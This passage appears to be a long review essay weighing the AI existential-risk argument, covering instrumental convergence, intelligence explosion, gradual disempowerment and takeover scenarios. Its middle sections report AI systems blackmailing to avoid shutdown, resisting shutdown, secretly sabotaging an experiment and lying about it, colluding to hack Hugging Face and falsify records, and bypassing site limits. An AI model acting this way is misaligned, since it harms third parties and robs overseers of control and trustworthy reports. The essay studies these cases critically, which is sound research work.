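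Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking over would be easy for an AI system that was sufficiently superior to us, so the downsides for the system would be small and the benefits very large. Gallow anticipates this reply, arguing that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is already assuming something about what the agent wants. He is right about downsides such as harming people, which count only if the system cares about them. But the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the system wants, and greater ability would presumably reduce it.

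Bostrom also expects resources to become easier to acquire as technology improves. Once a system could build a spacecraft that copies itself, it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to plan better and to defend the planet. But Bostrom limits this claim to systems that have such technology and no serious rivals. He says that agents without this technology may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and that competition with equally powerful agents changes the picture in ways we don't fully understand.

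Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also reply that a system could seek power even if power isn't the best means to its end. Drinking water may be the most important thing you can do to stay alive, but you also look after your health in other ways. Similarly, a system that could do many things at once might work directly on its goal while also gathering power. This is plausible for quiet forms of power, such as saving money, but less so for an open attempt at a takeover, which could provoke people into stopping the system's main work as well.

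### Open-ended goals

The strongest reply to Sharadin is about goals that an agent can never finish achieving. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast "have fun tonight" with "maximize pleasure", which has no limits in time or space. They think extreme resources would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate resources. They also expect AI systems to have such goals, because there are strong incentives to build systems with them.

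Sharadin has two answers. First, Bostrom's conclusion is supposed to hold for almost any goal, but nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. Second, even if more resources would always be useful, it doesn't follow that trying to get an extreme amount is a better plan than trying to get a moderate amount.

I think Sharadin's first answer refutes the thesis as a claim about nearly all possible goals, but does much less to weaken the argument for AI risk. That argument depends on the goals companies are likely to give their systems, by design or by accident. Some of these goals, like repairing a program or delivering milk, have a natural end, but a retailer that wants more revenue this year will want still more next year, without limit.

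However, a company can have an open-ended goal without its AI system having one. The retailer could give its system a series of limited tasks, such as reducing delivery times by a tenth, and choose each new task itself. It could also ask the system for as much revenue as possible within a fixed budget and a set of rules. Depending on how training turns out, the system's goals might then include following the rules, or only increasing revenue.

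Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider systems that don't maximise anything but rely on habits learned in training. They think such systems could still seek power, because training favours habits that help in reaching goals, and power-seeking can be one of them. Useful systems will probably also be able to plan, and a system that plans can recognise how power would help it. But they concede that these systems, and ones with limited goals, may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than people sometimes assume. They claim that the argument from instrumental convergence is credible, not that it has been established.

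They add that misaligned AI would be dangerous even if the thesis were false. Suppose we learned that extraterrestrials with the power to enslave or destroy us were on their way, and that we couldn't predict what they wanted. We would be alarmed even without an argument that most aliens seek power. Our uncertainty would be a good reason to take precautions, but it wouldn't show that the aliens were probably hostile. The argument that the future will very likely be bad needs a claim of that kind about AI systems.

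Whether an AI system seeks power depends on its circumstances as well as its goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes instrumental goals as conditionally necessary, meaning that an agent needs certain means if it has a given end, a long time to pursue it and a particular environment. He concludes that people should expect to manage such goals rather than eliminate them.

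## Have AI systems been seen seeking power or resisting shutdown?

AI systems have blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid a shutdown, and have broken into a real company's computers to learn how a test's scoring worked. Both look like instrumental convergence, in which systems seek power because it is useful for many goals. But the systems could instead have been pursuing one task too hard or imitating stories about AI. These explanations lead to different expectations about more capable systems.

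### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails indicating that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, and comparable behaviour in other companies' models. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. Without a threat or a conflict, models mostly behaved safely, according to The Decoder, and instructions not to cause harm only partly helped.

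This is good evidence that a model can recognise a threat to its continued operation and harm someone to remove it, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. But the researchers supplied both the threat and the secret, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

In a later test described by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude reported that a new model seemed to have failed a safety evaluation. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to drop the matter, but it kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. The Bureau noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about the company's incentives and what the findings can prove. The lead researcher replied that the scenarios still expose serious gaps in control. Claude also seems to have acted out of concern about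 safety, so the test is better evidence of whether models obey than of whether they seek power.

### Shutdown and conflicting instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models usually resisted, but the rate depended heavily on the instructions.

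| Instruction about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| A warning that it was coming | 88% to 95% (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) |
| Comply with it | 0% (GPT-5), 2% (o3), 72% (Grok 4) |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | 67% (Grok 4) |
| It takes priority over every other instruction | 2% (Grok 4) |

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that resisting did no significant harm to anyone, and that when the instructions were clearer, one model accounted for most of the remaining resistance.

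A Google DeepMind team then made the instructions even clearer by explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the team told them the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them after they were wiped. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more after hearing this.

The experiment therefore suggests that some models prioritize finishing a task over following an instruction to stop, but it is only weak evidence of a drive to survive. Grok 4 put the task first in most runs even after a plain request to comply, which would matter if the task were dangerous.

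### Sabotage in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with new simulations. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. Its team plans to alter a model in a way that Gemini believes will stop the model from saying it withdraws consent. Gemini has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post.

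In the clearest run, Gemini secretly changed the experiment so that the alteration had no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions, writing that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, secretly in 11 and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. All 11 models other than Gemini interfered openly in between two and 13 of their 20 runs, for example by putting the experiment on hold without permission and telling the team.

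These rates are rough because there were so few runs. Gemini's 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs might still do so up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also looked for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this one mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may expose some models' weaknesses more than others'.

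Gemini might have been playing along with what it thought was a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in one. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference far too small to show whether it was playing along.

The sabotage bears mainly on the bad-goals premise. Gemini acted on a moral objection and deceived the people in charge, which supports the claim that a model may pursue values against its developers' wishes. It gained no resources and wasn't protecting itself. Its behavior was also very different from the scheming that Carlsmith describes, since a committed schemer would presumably have lied when questioned.

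At least one agent has tried to coerce someone outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues recount that after a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. An agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This is impossible for roughly 30% to 40% of the programs, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

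METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work separately, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

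Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected.

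METR used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack at its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring system, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
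| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are the best evidence of power-seeking here, because such access is useful for many purposes. But the agents were gathering it as part of a project to cheat on a test, and METR doesn't report that they had any plans for it afterwards.

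The agents also didn't treat their own survival as especially valuable. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin or end their runs, because the results would help the others. One of them still had a very large budget but thought its attempt was already spoiled. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the idea that survival is only a means to an end, but not the simplest account of the incident, in which each agent just wanted a high score for itself. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that earlier training in collaboration might explain the teamwork, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

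The incident is strong evidence for the goal-directedness premise. The agents kept working on a difficult objective for days, divided up the work, and joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget, so the project could outlast individual runs.

METR's account is more moderate evidence for the bad-goals premise. The agents plainly cared too little about other people's property, but nothing in the account shows that they wanted a particular future for the world. They put considerable effort into falsifying records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of such falsification. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scoring system rather than people.

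METR's account has important gaps. The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had carried out about 5% of the activity. They found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that such an investigation should not be called independent. Another blamed ExploitGym, which instructed agents to hack and then gave many of them tasks they couldn't complete honestly. METR agrees that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

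### Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes less dramatic behaviour by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access requirement, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

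None of these actions would have given Claude much lasting influence, so they are weak evidence of power-seeking. But they suggest that a model working on a task may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around, as the bad-goals premise predicts for systems that care about their objective and too little about anything else.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in all four Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. We can't treat four in 481 million as the chance of misbehaviour, though, because Claude probably had no opportunity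 to do anything similar in most of those transcripts.

Another incident is harder to explain as an honest mistake than one in which a model attacks real systems because its instructions call them simulated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

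Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. So a model's conclusion that a situation is simulated may sometimes be a rationalisation, and bad behaviour in a test may be informative even when the model says it knows it is being tested.

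### Power, a task or a story?

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. One reader's simpler interpretation was that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

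The simpler interpretation doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged only because that would stop it from playing chess, and an agent that steals credentials to pass a test is similarly gaining power as a means to an end. The effect on the long-run future depends on whether the agent would stop once it had passed. If it would, the danger is closer to reckless damage done while completing a task than to an attempt to take control of the world.

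The third explanation is imitation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's view that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This fits a view described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, in which Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI is generating. On that view, blackmail is a natural next step in a story about a secret affair and a 5 p.m. shutdown.

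Anthropic also says it has eliminated this behaviour from newer models. We would expect this if the behaviour was imitation and better training gave Claude a different character to play. But we might see the same improvement if training had taught the models to behave well in situations resembling a famous test. Imitation seems a poor explanation of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents spent days on technical problems that followed from their beliefs about the scoring.

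We could distinguish the three explanations better by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

| Change | If power is a means to many goals | If the agent pursues only its task | If the agent imitates stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell ExploitGym agents that only the flag counts | Some keep gathering access | They submit the flag and stop | No clear prediction |
| Announce a shutdown after the task is finished | Agents still resist | Agents comply | Agents resist if the scene resembles a story about rogue AI |
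| Keep the incentives but make the scene dull | Little change | Little change | Less misconduct |

OpenAI has deactivated the main model, but researchers could try the first change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The DeepMind team's result resembles the second change, since the models complied once they understood that people wanted them to shut down. That is evidence against those models having a general drive to survive, but they were solving maths problems and had little to gain from staying on.

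Experiments like these would be more informative than models' own explanations, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to learn what motives were behind them and how training and circumstances produced those motives.

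## Could AI systems take control of the future from humans?

The control premise is true only if AI systems with bad goals could reach a position where people can no longer deactivate them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained real credentials but didn't reach that position, because OpenAI could still deactivate their main model. On the sudden route, AI systems would reach it within days or months, through an intelligence explosion or a decisive technology. On the gradual route, people would hand over resources and decisions to AI systems for years, until they couldn't take them back.

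A sudden takeover requires AI systems to become far more capable than people before people can respond. A gradual takeover could happen with a much smaller gap in ability, but it would leave people far more time to change course. An objection to one route may therefore do little to weaken the case for the other.

### Would AI improve itself explosively?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent by improving itself. He criticises a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Rapid growth often levels off before it gets that far. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

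Bostrom's model starts from this equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort put into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. A system that does its own design work gains optimisation power as it improves, so whether its intelligence grows explosively depends on how quickly further improvements get harder.

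Suppose that each time a system doubles in capability, it can do twice as much research, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the second doubling | Time to become about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 2 years |
| 15% more | 7 months | 2 years and 4 months |
| Twice as much | 1 year | 10 years |
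| Four times as much | 2 years | About 1,000 years |

Thorstad argues that improvements get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

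That figure is less of a problem for Bostrom than it sounds. There were about 21 doublings in those years, so each took only about 15% more effort than the one before. In the table, this delays the thousandfold increase by four months.

Another, much more important objection from Thorstad is that better hardware doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If AI research is similar, a system with twice the hardware won't be twice as good a researcher.

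A company that doubles its hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI system, so its AI workforce could double even if no copy became more intelligent. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects that a single AI able to match the best human AI researchers would provide hundreds of thousands of tireless workers. He thinks they might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months.

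The copies would still have to wait for anything they couldn't speed up. If they could speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the rest, the whole process could become at most ten times faster. Thorstad's examples of slow steps include mining materials, building factories and generating power.

Experiments are another slow step because they use scarce computing power. AI systems might choose experiments better than people do, and so learn more from the same amount of computing power, but that wouldn't make factories any faster to build.

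Thorstad also doubts that a burst of rapid progress is much evidence of what comes later. He criticises David Chalmers for citing Alan Turing's achievements in support of the idea of an intelligence explosion, because Turing worked at the very start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still to come.

A sudden takeover is harder to explain without an intelligence explosion, because slower progress gives competitors time to catch up and everyone time to learn about the danger. Thorstad adds that even deliberately using all existing nuclear weapons to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that an AI system could hack banks, manipulate people or misfire weapons is therefore not enough to show that it could cause one.

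### One genius or a whole society?

Grace objects that humans don't owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from what millions of people have discovered and shared, and from institutions that let strangers work together. A machine as intelligent as one person but without that shared knowledge and those institutions would be about as powerful as Alice.

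It is a mistake to expect a system slightly more intelligent than a person to invent better weapons than a society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though one of them was the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

But AI systems can read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that they will be better than us at absorbing information and coordinating. She therefore thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, and how much of it serves their own goals. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The hundreds of thousands of copies that Bengio describes would outnumber the staff of the Manhattan Project. Grace's objection is convincing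 when applied to a single system, but much less so when applied to all the systems a company has.

She also thinks we should compare AI systems with people who have the latest tools. An AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 with an image generator. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, distinguish it from capability, and argue that humans are powerful because of their technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

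They accept that chess is an exception, since a person playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think this is because chess rewards speed, which matters in few other areas. One of Grace's readers disagreed, arguing that if AI is better than a human, two AIs will be better than a human and an AI.

Grace lists some reasons why an agent might have an advantage over a person with tools. The agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate program. She doesn't think smoothness matters much for large decisions such as buying a house, because the buyer has time to use a calculator. But someone approving a thousand decisions an hour can't check each one.

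The comparison also assumes that people's tools won't work against them. Many of those tools are now AI agents, so if training gives agents bad goals, people may be relying on the systems they need protection from.

### How far can AI surpass human performance?

No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, because good play guarantees at least a draw. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and she suspects that some important tasks have little of it. Forks, for instance, may already be 95% as good as they can be. Other tasks are so chaotic that extra intelligence soon stops helping. In her example, AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than humans can.

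Overall, though, Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom. She expects plenty in tasks that people do inefficiently. For example, it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat us at arithmetic, because we can keep only a few digits in our heads. She also expects plenty in tasks where thinking time limits people's speed and working twice as fast is twice as good.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They think chance limits everyone's accuracy, and that trained people are already close to the limit.

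Forecasting contests can test this prediction. If AI systems clearly outperform teams of trained forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about how much room there is to improve on human forecasting.

They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing tests don't settle this, because participants lose little or nothing by giving in. In one study, participants who gave in lost a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would donate anyway.

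People who accept the argument reply that it only requires AI systems to have room to outperform humans in the tasks that matter for taking over. A small advantage can be enough in a contest. For example, a slightly better bidder can win every auction. Grace agrees that AI systems could beat humans in such contests, but she expects each side to respond. Brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers, for instance, and trials might turn out much as before.

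The size of the advantage also affects how long people have to respond. Suppose companies run entirely by AI own 1% of a country's capital, and the rest grows at 3% a year. The AI-run companies will own half in about 70 years if their capital grows at 10% a year, or in about 475 years if it grows at 4%.

### Would intelligence be enough?

Intelligence helps people gain power, but they also need money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Grace knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh disadvantages in everything else.

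AI systems start with serious disadvantages. They can't vote or own property, and the money they earn goes to their owners. People also have reason to distrust them, since nobody can reliably check what their goals are. An employer might therefore choose a slightly less capable person over an AI system, even if the system would have done the job well.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to monitor AI systems, give them access only to what a task requires, and test them on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. A system might behave well only until it had enough power to act otherwise, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can work on it by examining the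 system's internal workings and using other AI systems to help.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this on several points, including the claim that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides, since agents got past restrictions that companies had relied on, but people found out and intervened.

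A popular version of the optimistic view is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call these chances "checkpoints". The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others point out that until the economy was fully automated, a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have a reason to keep us alive. People could also turn it off or refuse to give it weapons.

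Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence would help much. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets and manipulate public opinion, so it might get what it needed without anyone knowingly agreeing to help. This reply is convincing if superintelligence arrives suddenly. But if progress is slow, weaker systems will reach some of the checkpoints first, and people can learn from what happens.

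But a checkpoint is useful only if people want to stop there, and they may not want to if each step is profitable. For example, a company may profit each time it gives an AI system another job, first setting prices, then choosing suppliers, then hiring managers.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy and other institutions through a continuation of existing trends, even if no AI system is openly hostile and no single breakthrough is decisive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen. As AI becomes more capable, companies use it more widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually many of them can't afford to meet their basic needs. Many AI systems contribute to this result, which nobody intends.

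An AI system could shape what a company does without owning anything, which weakens Grace's point about rights and property. Suppose a family owns a retailer whose AI system handles its prices, contracts and political lobbying. The family keeps the profits and can overrule the system. But if they no longer understand the business, and lose money whenever they interfere, they may stop interfering and leave the company's decisions to the system.

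The family could still replace the system, but if every available replacement pursues revenue in much the same way, doing so won't give them much more say over the company's direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will discourage people from handing too much control to AI, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence.

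Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, social media, is less encouraging. Companies competed to build more compelling feeds, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to show that a particular feed caused a particular harm. A gradual loss of human influence would be more like this than like a car crash, since no single decision would clearly be to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor take such slow, widespread harms very seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry between armies could put strong pressure on people to give up control.

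Cappelen and colleagues note that AI becomes harder to remove as its use spreads through an economy. They know of no good examples of a society permanently banning automation in a field because of worker unrest. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A ban in Europe might also fail to stop the United States or China from using AI, which would give them an economic lead.

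*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress could be interrupted because people who lose their wages buy less, which could reduce the profits that pay for AI development. They may also vote for politicians who promise to restrict it. These reactions could prevent a slow loss of control, but only if they come while workers and voters still have influence.

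### Does the argument prove too much about corporations?

Grace tests the argument by replacing "superhuman AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals because it is profitable. Their goals differ from human wellbeing, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals we would like. They can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The same reasoning implies that corporations will take control of the future and make it very bad, but few people expect this. If some difference between corporations and AI systems explains why, Grace says, the argument should include it.

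People who accept the argument point to two differences between corporations and AI systems. First, a corporation consists of a small part of humanity and can grow only by hiring more people, whereas an AI company can copy its systems. Second, employees have their own aims, so they argue, leave and report wrongdoing. Copies of one AI system might work together much more smoothly.

These are good reasons to worry more about AI systems than about corporations. But they show that pursuing bad goals and being more capable than any individual aren't enough to make something an existential threat. It must also be able to grow very large, act as a single agent and do without the cooperation of people who disagree with it. The argument is incomplete until someone shows that AI systems will have these features to a sufficient degree.

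Corporations could also gain these features by using AI. Today, a company that wants to do something terrible needs staff who will carry it out, but if it replaced them with AI systems, it could go ahead unless the systems refused. Bengio adds that corporations already look for loopholes in the law, and legislators keep closing the ones that corporations find. He doubts that legislators would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence, which would find loopholes faster than any team of lawyers.

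### Would AI systems work together against us?

People who accept the argument have a general reply to many of Grace's objections. She asks what slightly superhuman systems could do, but companies will go on to build more capable ones, because people want things that are very hard to achieve. At some point, these systems will be able to overpower us.

This would be decisive if the rest of the world stayed the same, but a system capable of taking over the world of 2022 might fail in a later world where people have more experience with AI and have other AI systems to protect them. Military technology offers a comparison. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. But no modern soldier can take over the world alone, because other people have modern weapons too.

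A lot therefore depends on whether those other systems would help us or join the takeover. Copies of the same model have much in common and might trust one another, and agents did cooperate in the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test. A plot to seize power would have to stay secret for longer, and the plotters would have to agree on what to do with the power afterwards. Military coups often fail because officers willing to betray a government may also betray one another. Making AI systems more cooperative could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on whom they cooperate with.

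Conflict between AI systems and humans also might not destroy us. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Rory Svarc points out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Those countries may want power but also care at least a little about people elsewhere.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this but see two problems. The first is that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can do the other serious damage. Humans might be unable to deter AI systems that were vastly more powerful. The second is that countries may well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. Bengio likewise thinks deals between rivals hold only when neither can be confident of defeating the other, and he compares a conflict with superintelligence to the European invasion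 of the Americas.

Svarc's comparison is therefore most useful if power is spread among many AI systems, some of which serve people. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model of such a world. Suppose, for illustration, that any superintelligent system has a 50% chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of getting all the world's resources or none. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and humanity will get about half the resources if the systems bargain peacefully. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half to a 50% chance of everything.

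However, this benefit disappears if the systems all turn out aligned or all turn out misaligned, as they might if developers train them in the same way. Humanity would then again face even odds of a good or bad outcome. The systems might also fight instead of bargaining, and destroying humanity might be easy even if aligned systems tried to protect it. Finally, aligned systems might be less capable, because making a system safe can reduce its performance. If misaligned systems had twice the bargaining power of aligned ones, humanity's share would fall from a half to a third.

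## Would a future shaped by AI systems' goals be bad?

If AI systems took control, people might be dead, miserable, or comfortable but with no say over what happened next. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to the claim that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the highest of his six estimates. Some people reject this claim, and whether they are right depends largely on what makes a future good.

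An AI takeover could be bad because it would harm the people alive when it happens, because humans would no longer govern themselves, or because the future would contain much less value than it might have. It could be terrible by one of these standards and acceptable by another.

### What would people lose?

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that AI systems might do to us:

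- **Domination.** They have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over a team without dominating it, because the players agree to the arrangement and benefit from it.
- **Incapacitation.** They leave people unable to build good lives, for example by taking the resources that people need for food and shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement.** They decide how civilisation develops, and humans have little or no influence over it.

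None of these follows just from AI systems becoming powerful. Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to seek power *to* do things, which is different from power *over* anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence while making other people healthier. So Bales asks why AI systems would gain power in ways that reduce ours.

AI systems might want to control people to use our labour or stop us from interfering. But this applies only to systems in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", which are strong enough to control us but still need our labour or fear our resistance. Much more powerful systems would have little reason to control us. Even systems within the zone might find trade cheaper and safer than force. A wealthy AI system that hired people at good wages might leave their daily lives much as they are now.

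Alternatively, AI systems might take resources we need, even if we were no use or threat to them. A system with modest goals would probably leave plenty for everyone else, so Bales thinks the worst outcomes depend on goals with a very broad scope, such as making as much money as possible forever. He considers the case for expecting such goals speculative.

In Bales's most interesting scenario, humans keep control of most of Earth and flourish there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. We would be disenfranchised, because nearly everything in the galaxy would happen without our influence, but nobody would be incapacitated. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, and notes that some people wouldn't call this scenario disempowerment.

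### Would the loss be permanent?

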